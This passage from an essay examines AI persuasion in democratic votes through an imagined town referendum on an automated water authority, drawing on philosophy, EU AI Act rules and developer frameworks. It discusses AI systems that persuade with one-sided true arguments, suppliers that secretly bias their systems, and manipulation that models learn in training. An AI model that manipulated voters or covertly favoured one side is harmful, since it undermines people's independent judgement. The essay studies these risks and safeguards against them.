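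These figures make persuasion look easier than it is, partly because they include opponents who would have changed sides anyway. If 10% would have done so, conversations with AI changed the minds of 38% of opponents, and conversations with people changed the minds of 14–24%. The campaign must then reach about 10% of opponents with AI or 16–27% without it. This correction makes the task harder in both cases but increases AI's relative advantage.

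The listeners were also paid volunteers. If the AI system converted ordinary voters at half the experimental rate, it would have to reach 16% of opponents. Agreeing with a policy on a rating scale is also easier than voting for it.

Finally, the effects fade. If we roughly assume that the share of opponents converted shrinks as much as the effects on ratings did over five to ten months, it would fall to about 14% of those reached with AI and 5% of those reached by people. A campaign that talked to voters that long before the referendum would then have to reach about 57% of opponents with AI to win. Without AI, it would lose even if it reached all of them.

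A campaign's gains are its reach multiplied by the share of listeners it converts. In the uncorrected figures, AI converts 1.4 to 2 times as many listeners as people do, so human campaigners who reach twice as many opponents do at least as well. Differences in reach can easily be larger than that. Hackenburg and colleagues note that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer. The plan would lose at the response rate of the midterm campaign described earlier, even if the AI system converted every opponent who replied.

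A poorly funded campaign may gain less from cheap AI than it hopes, unless it already has members, a mailing list or the trust of local people. AI companies already have an audience in the people who consult their assistants every day.

### Who restricts argument

Even someone who dislikes this may think that stopping it would be worse. To prevent the twenty residents from using their system, somebody would have to decide which arguments voters may hear, and officials who want the plan to fail would be tempted to decide in their own favour. Dworkin discusses a related argument by the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who held that a ban on censorship protects democracy even when the majority wants censorship, because an election shows what the people want only if they are free to inform themselves.

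McKenna's political argument is that people who agreed on rules for persuasive AI would still disagree about whether a particular campaign met them. The rules might allow campaigns to use AI only for true conclusions, with valid arguments, a fair balance of views and good intentions. McKenna imagines health officials using AI to encourage people to take a new vaccine. Someone who thinks the vaccine's risks outweigh its benefits will regard the campaign as illegitimate, however carefully the officials follow the rules. The rules therefore do not settle the dispute about the vaccine or the resulting dispute about the use of AI.

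But even when the government stays out of the argument, those who supply arguments can impose their own restrictions. This matters because hardly anyone can think of all the good arguments on a difficult issue, so people rely on friends, newspapers, universities and others to supply them. McKenna calls this a "marketplace of arguments", which ideally offers a representative sample, with all the central arguments on each side and weaker ones in proportion.

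McKenna thinks a few suppliers could come to dominate this market for two reasons that reinforce each other. AI can generate huge numbers of arguments in minutes, whereas people need time and effort to produce arguments and get others to notice them. And only a handful of companies have the money, skills and infrastructure to build leading AI systems, so ordinary people can't respond by building their own. The companies' arguments could crowd out everyone else's without being better. Even if the companies promote conclusions they sincerely believe, they could still leave people with a distorted sample of the arguments.

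This claim has difficulties. McKenna admits that people will disagree about what a representative sample would contain, because each side tends to think the balance of arguments favours its own view. Entering the market may also be easier than he suggests. Researchers have made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so someone who wants persuasive arguments may not need a leading company's help. But a newcomer still has to find an audience, which the largest suppliers already have.

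Hackenburg and colleagues add that suppliers could gain power even if all users had equal access to the best systems. Suppose both campaigns in the town lease the same system at the same price. It argues for the plan as strongly as it can when the supporters ask for help, but gives the opponents only a cautious summary of both sides, because the supplier has decided that attacks on automated government are irresponsible.

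Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why the supplier's power might be objectionable even if it never treats anyone this way. Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, a condition he calls domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, but not honest advice, so the twenty residents don't dominate voters merely by giving them good reasons. But if the supplier can secretly change what its system tells the whole town, voters depend on its goodwill, even if it has always been fair.

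A defender of free argument could answer that newspaper owners have similar power, and that democracies tolerate it because readers can see a newspaper's political line and buy a different paper. This is a good answer where people can switch suppliers and can tell when a system is favouring one side, but a much weaker one otherwise.

In Pettit's view, power also stops being domination when the people subject to it can control how it is used. A law requiring a supplier to serve both campaigns equally would limit the supplier without preventing any resident from making an argument, although people would still disagree about whether the supplier had complied. The case against censorship, though a strong reason not to ban the residents' campaign, is therefore a weak reason to leave suppliers unregulated.

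### When the defence holds

If only the supporters have an AI system, the defence still partly holds, because voters can refuse to be convinced and silencing the campaign would still be censorship. Dworkin's point about unequal talent supports the defence only if the opponents had a fair chance to lease a system themselves. The argument from rivalry fails because there is no comparable rival. Voters may learn some true things from the campaign, but mostly things that favour the plan. With the experimental conversion rate and the closer split, the supporters could overturn the majority by talking to 8% of their opponents.

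The defence is much stronger if both campaigns have equally good systems. Suppose each system talks to 15% of the other side's voters and converts 48% of them. The plan gains 3,744 votes and loses 3,456, so it finishes with 48,288 and fails. Even if each system talked to every voter on the other side, the plan would get 49,920 votes and still narrowly fail.

This result depends on the systems not being too persuasive. If each talked to all the voters on the other side and converted 60% of them, the plan would win with 50,400 votes, because it started with more opponents than supporters. The result also depends on both systems reaching an equal share of the other side's voters. A campaign whose system talks to 30% of the other side, while its rival's talks to 5%, has much the same advantage as if it had the only system.

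Now suppose both campaigns lease their systems from one supplier, and the opponents' system gives cautious summaries that convert only 24% of the plan's supporters who talk to it. Each system again talks to 15% of the other side. The plan still gains 3,744 votes but loses only 1,728, so it passes with 50,016 votes. The supplier has decided the referendum even though both campaigns have equal access and reach.

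The argument from rivalry therefore depends on independent suppliers, and so does much of the hope that AI will inform voters and help poorly funded campaigns. Separate companies aren't necessarily independent. Two firms that build their products on the same underlying model may pass on the same bias. Even firms with separate models might all refuse to argue for a position that their lawyers consider risky, which would leave its supporters without a supplier.

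## Whether the more able may decide for everyone else

The democratic defence of persuasion assumes that voters keep their votes. But if the twenty residents understand water supply far better than their neighbours, they may start to wonder why the neighbours should be able to stop them. Some people who have wondered this conclude that the less able need protection from their own choices, while others conclude that everyone else needs protection from how the less able vote.

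### How normal people could become incompetent

The philosopher Daniel Wikler developed the argument from protection in a 2009 chapter on whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. Hanson (2009) quotes its main passages in *Future Incompetence*. Wikler observes that people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities often don't think of themselves as dull when they live on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. Their ability hasn't changed, but getting by in the city takes more of it, because the majority has arranged city life to suit its own level of ability. Those who can't cope then need supervision, and the majority takes away some of their rights to protect them.

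The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A society may restrict the liberties of people who aren't competent to run their own lives, in order to protect them.
2. Whether someone is competent depends on how hard ordinary life is in that society.
3. A majority may arrange ordinary life to suit its own abilities, even if this makes some people incompetent.
4. A cognitively enhanced majority could make life so hard that unenhanced people of normal ability were no longer competent.
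5. So it could restrict their liberties on the same ground that societies accept now.

Wikler asks whether people born or engineered to be clever would be within their rights to do this, and answers, "In a word: yes."

He was thinking of changes to people's brains, but AI help could have the same effect. Suppose the town's automated water authority offers 400 tariffs and changes the prices every hour. Residents with AI systems have the AI choose a tariff, and they pay less than before. Residents without them run up debts they don't understand, though they are no less intelligent than before and nobody has lied to them. To help them, the council appoints guardians to manage their accounts.

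Most people accept step 1 in some form, but that form may be quite limited. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* (the title uses the vocabulary of its time) questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. It argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom without removing protection they need. For example, a woman might need a guardian to sell her house but not to decide whom to live with. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, likewise want to respect the decisions of people with marginal autonomy while protecting them from harm. If this is all that present practice supports, the council could perhaps take over some residents' water accounts, but it would need a further argument to take away their votes. Wikler himself says that humane regimes try to preserve as much free choice as they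 can, so this objection narrows his conclusion without refuting it.

Step 2 is partly right. In English law, a person can make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her choice, which takes more ability when the decision is complicated. But the law also requires others to give her all practicable help before they treat her as incapable, and it is enough if she understands a simple explanation. A resident who can't make sense of 400 tariffs may still understand "this one saves you £12 a month, but the price doubles in a drought". An AI system could give her that explanation, and a council that could easily provide one would not be justified, by this standard, in treating her as incapable.

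Step 4 has some support. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* suggests that advanced societies seem to demand more and more cognitive capacity, while ageing may be reducing the capacity of their populations. However, a system can become harder to run and easier to use at the same time. A modern water network is far more complicated than a village well, but turning on a tap is easier than drawing a bucket. So an enhanced majority could make life harder for everyone else, but would not necessarily do so.

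Step 3 is the most doubtful. Suppose a landlord removes the ramp from his building and then tells a tenant who uses a wheelchair that, since she can't get out alone, he will decide when she goes out. The difficulty he created doesn't entitle him to control her. Wikler answers that majorities already create such difficulties, and that nobody thinks the right to self-determination rules out every arrangement that is bad for the less talented. This is true, since any way of organising a town will suit some residents better than others, but it doesn't follow that the majority may choose any arrangement it likes. The authority could offer one flat tariff alongside the other 400, which would cost very little and keep nearly everyone competent. If the council preferred to appoint guardians, it would be hard to believe that its main aim was to protect people.

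Wikler wonders whether the prospect of guardians troubles people only because this time they would be the ones under guardianship. Hanson turns this into a test by asking paternalists whether they would accept having their own lives run by people with greatly enhanced minds. A consistent paternalist could say yes, so the test doesn't refute paternalism, but it does challenge anyone who believes in guardians only because he expects to be one.

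### Competence as a fixed minimum

In *Protecting civil liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, Gentzel (2023) answers Wikler from within classical liberalism. On this view, competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but enhanced people may not do the same to people of normal ability, because everyone who meets the minimum standard of competence has the same liberties, however much cleverer some of them are.

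Wikler could reply that if cars became much faster, the town might reasonably make the driving test harder, and the motorist might then fail it. To answer Wikler, a liberal needs a minimum standard that does not rise when ordinary life becomes harder.

*A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation* explains that John Stuart Mill meant his principle of liberty only for "human beings in the maturity of their faculties", and that he thought nobody should coerce people for their own good once they had reached that point. Mill connected this maturity with the ability to improve through discussion. Someone who can understand reasons, form plans and correct them when they go wrong has this ability both in the city and on the farm. So the resident who can't choose a tariff is competent but needs help, which the council should give her.

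This minimum could lead to serious harm. Life might become so complicated that no explanation was enough to stop unenhanced people from regularly signing away their homes. A liberal would then have to allow this or restrict what enhanced people could do, for instance by refusing to enforce contracts that an ordinary person couldn't understand. The restriction seems better because it puts the burden on the people who made life complicated.

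Somebody also has to decide who meets the minimum. Mill excluded children, but also whole societies he called "backward", for which he thought benevolent despotism could be appropriate. He spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. A fixed minimum is little protection against rulers who can declare that their subjects fall short of it.

### Whether enhanced people would count for more

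Gentzel's reply concerns liberties, and it could fail if radically enhanced people were no longer the moral equals of everyone else. A being's moral status is how much it counts morally in its own right. Most people think a person counts for more than a sheep, and that all persons count equally. The philosopher Allen Buchanan explains this equality by treating personhood as a threshold: anyone who can reason about what to do, and can hold others accountable and be held accountable by them, has full moral status. On this view, improving these abilities further would enhance a person without raising their moral status.

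Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that personhood may be only a weak threshold, where moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones do. Similarly, a language school puts students of varied ability in its intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced one. Agar then argues by induction. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Since practical reasoning can apparently improve without limit, there is probably at least one further category, which he calls post-persons. Buchanan objects that nobody can say what would qualify a being for it. Agar thinks we should expect this, because anyone who understood the necessary kind of reasoning could do it, and would therefore already be a post-person.

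If Agar is right, ordinary people would be in danger even from post-persons who always behaved morally. Humans conduct painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and most people consider this permissible. By the same reasoning, post-persons might be entitled to experiment on ordinary people. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating such beings. He thinks their victims couldn't fairly complain about the experiments, but could complain about the earlier decision to create beings entitled to conduct them.

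Agar also thinks ordinary people should defer to sincere enhanced beings about who has higher status. He compares this with mathematics, where he accepts on others' authority that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. But an ordinary person can check this equation with algebra. If *x* is 0.999…, then 10*x* is 9.999…, and subtracting the first from the second gives 9*x* = 9, so *x* is 1. She has no comparable way to check the claim that someone else counts for more than she does. The enhanced beings who make that claim also stand to gain if she believes it. That is a reason for caution even if they are sincere, since sincere people often believe what suits them.

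It isn't clear, either, that better moral reasoning would lead to Agar's conclusion. He relies on Michael Smith's view that moral truths are what people would agree on if they were ideally rational and informed. The best examples of growing agreement, such as the rejection of slavery and the recognition of women's rights, gave equal standing to people whom others had ranked below themselves. Enhanced beings might extend this to animals and decide that experiments on monkeys had been wrong. That would undermine Agar's induction, which treats what humans now do to animals as a guide to what is permissible.

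None of this would help the twenty residents, because using a better tool doesn't give someone a higher moral status. If it did, they would lose that status when the lease on their AI system ended.

### From knowing more to ruling

People who are moral equals may still have unequal political power. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes an argument that resembles Wikler's. Adults don't let children vote, and they run institutions too complex for some cognitively disabled adults to take part in. By the same reasoning, "superenhanced" beings might be entitled to set up political arrangements too sophisticated for everyone else. Douglas adds that becoming liable to such exclusion might itself be a harm. The comparison with children is weak, because children grow up and get the vote, whereas unenhanced people might be excluded for life.

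The case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, doesn't depend on enhancement. *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement* (Danaher 2013) reconstructs it from the work of David Estlund, who rejects it. The argument has three premises. First, there are standards of correctness for political decisions that don't depend on how the decisions are made. Second, in any society, some people know these standards better than others. Third, decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most or all of the authority. The conclusion is that a society should concentrate authority in them.

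Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) is the best-known recent defence of this conclusion. Brennan compares the electorate to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a man out of prejudice, it would be unjust to enforce the verdict. Voters also impose their decisions on people who can't easily escape them, and many voters know very little about politics. Brennan therefore thinks people have a right to a competent electorate. He considers remedies such as a knowledge test for voters, extra votes for people who pass one, and an expert council that could veto laws.

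Gentzel's reply to Wikler doesn't answer this argument, because Brennan isn't being paternalistic. Someone who votes for a bad water authority helps impose it on the other 99,999 voters, whereas choosing a bad water tariff mainly hurts the chooser. Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes even though he firmly opposed coercing competent adults for their own good.

Estlund argues that being right doesn't give anyone authority over others. A doctor may know exactly what her patient should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to force him to eat it. Estlund thinks that political coercion needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that no choice of rulers by their wisdom would pass this test. Danaher reports that Estlund calls the difficulty "Who will know the knowers?" The town might agree about which engineer knows most about pipes, but not about who is best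 at weighing lower bills against a secure supply for the poorest districts. An examination wouldn't settle this, because somebody would have to write the questions, and the people who did badly might share interests that the examiners had overlooked.

Brennan can reply that democracy also coerces people who object to it, including well-informed people who object to being ruled by ignorant voters. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks equal votes need no justification. But equal votes don't require anyone to accept being ranked as less wise than others. Only a substantial gain in the quality of decisions would outweigh that advantage, although Estlund himself thinks democracy has to do better than choosing policies at random.

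Danaher doubts that Estlund's answer is enough. If the reasons for a decision are too complex for most citizens, they may resist it, or they may defer to the experts because they are reluctant to second-guess them. In an example he discusses from the philosopher Dean Machin, a government bans private schools on the basis of long reports and costings that few parents could follow. Danaher proposes improving everyone's ability to acquire knowledge by adding biomedical enhancement to education. Citizens could then understand the reasons for decisions, and an elite would have a smaller knowledge gap to exploit.

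AI assistants might do some of this by explaining the reports to parents. But Danaher also hopes enhancement would make voters more independent of one another, and parents who all asked the same assistant about the schools would become less independent.

### Whether equal votes assumed equal minds

In April 2026, Lovén argued in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that AI threatens an assumption behind equal voting. Lovén thinks "one person, one vote" assumes that citizens bring roughly uniform cognitive capacity to a decision, which makes it fair and feasible to weight their votes equally. The assumption survived industrialisation because owning machines didn't make anyone think better. Lovén argues that a citizen's cognitive capacity now depends on which AI model she can run, who trained it and on whose data.

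Anyone who values voting only as a way of finding the right answer should worry that this view supports giving more able people more votes. If voters make mistakes independently, the most accurate way to combine their votes on a yes-or-no question is to give each voter a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is her chance of being right. A voter who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. So if AI help raised some residents from 60% to 90%, by this rule each of them should have more than five times as many votes as a neighbour without it. This holds only if they don't all repeat what the same model tells them.

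Few people defend equal votes only as a way of finding the right answer. Other reasons are that everyone has to live under the laws, that a vote helps people protect interests others overlook, and that equal votes express the idea that nobody is anyone else's natural ruler. These reasons depend little, if at all, on people having similar abilities. Democracies haven't treated similar ability as a condition for equal votes either. In 2006, for example, Britain abolished the common-law rule that could bar people from voting because of their mental state.

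Lovén is more convincing in warning that access to leading models could determine who can take part in politics effectively, making influence unequal even when votes are equal. Lovén proposes treating models and computing power as public infrastructure, but warns that each way of doing this moves the risk of capture elsewhere. A public cooperative, for example, would free residents from dependence on a private supplier but give power to whoever wrote its rules for allocating computing time.

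### Keeping experts and machines answerable

If the town does vote for the automated authority, several limits could stop it from becoming the town's ruler, though each prevents a different abuse.

The authority could be required to give residents reasons they can check, for example when it cuts off one district first in a drought. This would make it harder to hide favouritism behind technical language. Machin recommends public bodies that explain expert findings, along with a free press, think tanks and freedom-of-information laws to keep the explanations honest. But a system that argues very well could give convincing reasons for a bad decision, so the duty to explain is a weak protection unless someone independent can test the explanation.

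Residents could also have a right to contest and reverse decisions. A household could appeal to a human tribunal against a mistaken disconnection, and the town could dismiss the authority. This would reduce domination in Philip Pettit's sense. However, the right to dismiss the authority would be of little use if the town no longer employed anyone who could run the pumps.

A stricter limit would let AI advise but not decide. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, apply this idea to systems that collect people's opinions and summarise where they agree. They recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews a single voter and then decides who will govern. In their view, a people has no single will that a machine could measure, and the result depends on how designers choose to represent the people's will. They think these summaries should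 work like a compass, showing people possible directions without prescribing a route, and that designers should let people question their choices.

This prevents a formal transfer of power, but officials might still approve whatever the system recommends. Lovén suggests measuring how often people disagree with the judgements of an institution that serves them, and how many choose a human-only alternative when they can. The town could also record how often its council rejects the system's advice. If the council never does, the system may in effect be governing the town, or its advice may simply be very good.

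Voters could keep the final decision or give it to a randomly selected assembly. Random selection prevents an elite from declaring itself qualified to rule, and the members have to live with the results like everyone else. They would also have more time than most voters to consider the question. In James Fishkin's deliberative polls, a random sample of the public is surveyed on an issue, learns about it, discusses it in small groups and is then surveyed again. As Revel and Pénigaud point out, these polls show what the public *would* think under better conditions, so the rest of the town may not recognise the decision as its own. An assembly of 150 is also a much easier target for a persuasive AI system than 100,000 voters, especially if the same system prepares its briefing papers.

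An epistocrat will object that all these limits reduce accuracy. Suppose the authority would be right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and voters overrule it on 20. If they are no better than chance at identifying its mistakes, they overturn 18 good decisions and two bad ones, leaving 74 right. Overruling the authority improves accuracy only if more than half of the decisions that voters overturn are wrong.

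This is a serious drawback where there is a right answer and the authority is likely to find it. But it also matters how long mistakes last. Suppose an authority that nobody can overrule is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes last for 30 years. That makes an average of 1.5 years of bad policy per decision. If the town's own decisions are right only 85% of the time, but it corrects its mistakes after four years, the average is 0.6 years. Voters will also reverse some good decisions. If each of these reversals takes four years to correct, the town loses its advantage once voters reverse about a quarter of its good decisions.

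The calculation doesn't apply to harm that a later vote can't undo. If sewage is entering a water main, the town can't wait for an assembly to meet, so it has good reason to let the most accurate system close the valve. It can still require the authority to account for the closure afterwards, and let its voters decide who goes without water in a drought.

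## Proposed safeguards against manipulation

The right to dismiss the water authority protects voters much less if a persuader can lead them to any decision it wants. Lawmakers, AI developers and researchers have proposed many safeguards, and most would hinder a persuader that lies or exploits tired people. It is harder to guard against a persuader that uses only true and relevant arguments, but chooses which ones to give and delivers them in large numbers. The twenty residents could run their campaign this way, and the experiments described earlier suggest that they would lose little persuasive force by giving up lies and the more obvious manipulative techniques.

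### The European ban on manipulative AI

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI. According to the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones. The ban applies only if a case meets four conditions:

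- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

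If the imaginary town were in the EU, the condition about marketing or use could cover both the supplier and the residents. The other conditions need interpretation, which the European Commission provides in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. These guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*.

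The guidelines define "techniques" broadly. Their examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. This might cover a campaign that hides its most damaging fact deep in a long list. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors", which could include a voter's tiredness after a double shift. A technique can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be, since a system may learn it in training. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The European Commission may excuse a system that makes things up by accident if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, but not in sensitive contexts such as elections.

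It is less clear whether true but selected arguments could count as a banned technique. The guidelines draw on consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. A regulator could use this reasoning against a campaign that shows voters eight favourable studies and hides 12 unfavourable ones. But the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as persuasion that is accurate, is open about the system's aims, and supports people's ability to evaluate what they hear. The residents say whose side they are on and tell no lies, but they are most likely to fail the last requirement, because few people can evaluate 37 claims in 14 minutes.

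The condition about impaired decisions would be hard to meet. Successful persuasion always leads to a decision the listener wouldn't otherwise have made, so a regulator would have to show that the campaign substantially reduced the listener's ability to decide. The European Commission says that an informed decision requires knowledge of the options and their risks and benefits. A voter who has heard only the case for the plan lacks some of that knowledge, but she may have known even less before the conversation, so the campaign could argue that it had improved her ability to decide.

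The regulator would also have to show significant harm. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types, and broader harm to society may compound these. A changed vote probably isn't enough by itself, so the regulator would have to point to consequences such as homes without water or a ruinous thirty-year contract. The campaign's legality therefore depends partly on the merits of the plan. If the automated authority would serve the town well, the residents could lawfully use the same techniques.

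Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, whereas they also count the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a harm. They add that harm too small to matter much to any one person may be large for a society. The guidelines give some weight to the number of people affected, but still require a significant effect on each individual. Under the guidelines, the ban should also be read narrowly, because a company that breaks it can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Read this way, the ban almost certainly doesn't cover a persuader who gives only true, relevant arguments.

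Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had announced any action under it and that responsibility for enforcing it was widely scattered.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained a separate power to enforce the rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must address several risks of large-scale harm, including harmful manipulation. This duty might reach persuasive power that the ban misses, since it concerns what a model could do to a whole society. So far there is little sign of how the AI Office will use its new power. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first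 formal requests for information, which the office sent on 29 August. Some concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring. In others, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

The Act's disclosure duties also began to apply on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must identify themselves as automated, deepfakes must carry a label, and AI-generated content must carry marks that software can detect. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the marking duty extends from 2 December to systems already on the market before August. These duties would have exposed the covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView, but they require nothing new of the twenty residents, who already tell every voter that they are using AI.

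A voter also can't see whether the supplier has instructed its system to favour one side, but an employee might know. The whistleblower tool mentioned in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* may therefore do more to reveal biased selection than a label on the chat window.

### What AI developers promise

Leading developers have disagreed about whether persuasion is a danger that should delay a model's release. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed it as one of four categories of serious risk. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the framework and said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new category covers models that people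 could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Anthropic's capability thresholds in 2025 covered weapons and automated AI research but not persuasion.

OpenAI's approach makes sense if the danger comes mainly from particular uses, such as fake grassroots campaigns, because a company can ban those uses and close the accounts responsible. But if the danger comes from thousands of individually acceptable conversations, no single request will look like a violation. In that case, a developer needs to measure a model's persuasive power before release and decide what precautions the model requires.

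Developers can test for manipulation by counting a model's manipulative techniques or by measuring how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which supplied the manipulation results in Google's safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro, how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far it changed beliefs and behaviour. A developer who counted only techniques would give a perfect score to a model that changed everyone's mind with honest, one-sided arguments. Measuring changes in belief would detect such a model, but would not show whether the changes were for the better.

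Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models not to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda. These versions allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience, but not manipulation aimed at particular people or groups. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mentions users' epistemic autonomy and asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and encourage independent thinking. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation.

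These rules mainly protect the person using the model. A voter who asks her assistant about the referendum should get a balanced answer. In the campaign's conversations, however, the users are the twenty residents trying to persuade voters. Anthropic's honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, so writing a persuasive essay on request doesn't break them, though Claude might refuse if it judged the essay harmful. Both companies' rules would probably allow honest advocacy for a water plan.

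The rules are also largely voluntary, and a company can change them, as OpenAI did with its framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds some outside pressure. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories, but Meta has not signed it. A company's rules also cannot bind people who run a freely available model on their own computers, so a campaign that wants to avoid one developer's rules may be able to use such a model instead.

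### Changing the conversation

Labeling messages as AI-written is the easiest safeguard to add, but it may not make them less persuasive. A label might lead people to discount a message or check it more carefully. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) tested this by showing about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, others that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. Most people believed the labels they saw, yet the message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. In the election experiments, models were also persuasive even though participants knew they were talking to one.

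A label that discloses the speaker's interests might do more than one that says "AI wrote this," since people react to signs of whose side a speaker is on. A voter who reads "The company that wants to run your water system paid for this conversation" has a reason to look for the other side's arguments. Learning that AI wrote the message gives her very little reason to do so, especially once most campaigns use AI. Even so, a sensible listener won't dismiss a true and relevant argument just because an interested party made it.

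There is better evidence for limits on speed and length. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed AI systems to a debater's pace and kept their messages short, the systems' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The slowed conversations had almost as many turns as the fast ones (6.4 compared with 6.5), so listeners hadn't simply given up waiting. Of the safeguards considered here, this is the only one that a randomised experiment has shown to greatly reduce the persuasiveness of conversational AI. A regulator could also enforce it by checking response times and word counts, without deciding whether anything the system said was true.

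A slowed system keeps about 70% of its effect, which still makes it as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and it can hold a thousand conversations at once. If the share of opponents it converts falls in the same proportion, from 48% to about 34%, the residents would have to reach 27% of the town's opponents instead of 19%. They could make up some of the loss by talking to the same voters again the next day, since the rule doesn't limit the number of conversations. The rule would also inconvenience people who want long, fast answers, such as a patient trying to understand a diagnosis. A legislature could avoid this by applying the rule only to paid political campaigns, but then it wouldn't cover an assistant that favoured one side when voters asked for advice.

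Labels and speed limits don't prevent the selective use of evidence. A duty to present contrary evidence might, depending on what it requires. In the earlier example, eight of the 20 studies on water bills favour the plan, and the voter starts at 50% and doesn't suspect that the campaign has left any studies out.

| What the campaign must show | Her resulting confidence that bills would fall |
|---|---|
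| Only the studies it chooses (eight favourable) | 96% |
| The same eight and one unfavourable study | 94% |
| Equal numbers (eight of each) | 50% |
| All 20 studies | 16% |

Requiring the campaign to mention one objection would hardly change the voter's mind. Requiring it to show equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable studies would help much more, but would still leave her far too confident in this case. In other cases, the same rule would make her too doubtful. If 18 of the 20 studies were favourable, she would see two on each side and stay at 50%, although the full evidence would justify near certainty. It would be better for the campaign to state how many studies it had found and what they concluded, which would give her the same information as all 20 studies without making her read them.

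The campaign could still skew such a count by defining a relevant study narrowly, or by paying for trials only where it expected good results. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor similarly reported everything and still doubled the number of convictions. There is also no neutral way to count the reasons for and against public control of water. A general duty of balance would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Voters expect campaigners to argue for one side, and a resident who speaks at a meeting shouldn't have to give half her time to her opponents' case. It seems fairer to require balance from assistants that present themselves as neutral, and from campaigns that promise to present both sides.

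Before a message reaches the voter, a person or another AI system could check its factual claims against reliable sources and remove the false ones. This would be worthwhile because, at the error rate expected of the most persuasive settings, about 11 of 37 claims would be inaccurate, and listeners notice few of them. But falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people, so checking would make voters' beliefs more accurate without much reducing how easily a campaign can change their minds, and it would have no effect on a campaign whose claims were all true.

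Lovén argues that AI has made plausible-looking work easy to produce while verification remains scarce, and proposes building tools for verification and for tracing the origin of content as a shared public resource instead of a commercial product. That might avoid relying on suppliers to check their own work. But a checker can more easily confirm last year's water prices than a forecast of how the authority would behave in a drought, and the forecasts matter more to the vote.

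Waiting periods rely on persuasion fading. EU consumer law already uses delay this way, usually letting people cancel online purchases within 14 days. A town could require campaigns to stop using AI persuasion for some time before a vote. France bans campaigning on the day before an election, but a single day would leave most of a conversation's effect intact. A month would weaken the effect further. If 40% of the town's converts still supported the plan by then, roughly in line with the study of 19 models, the residents would have to reach about 47% of its opponents.

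The month's delay would achieve little if the system could keep persuading voters during it, for example by sending every convert a reminder the evening before the vote. A ban on all AI conversations about the referendum would prevent this, but it would also stop voters from asking an assistant to explain the ballot paper. The town might instead vote twice, some months apart, before signing a contract it can't easily leave. This would give engineers and opponents time to examine the campaign's claims, which seems more valuable than letting its influence fade. People forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so a voter who returns to her old opinion hasn't necessarily found a reason to reject the new one.

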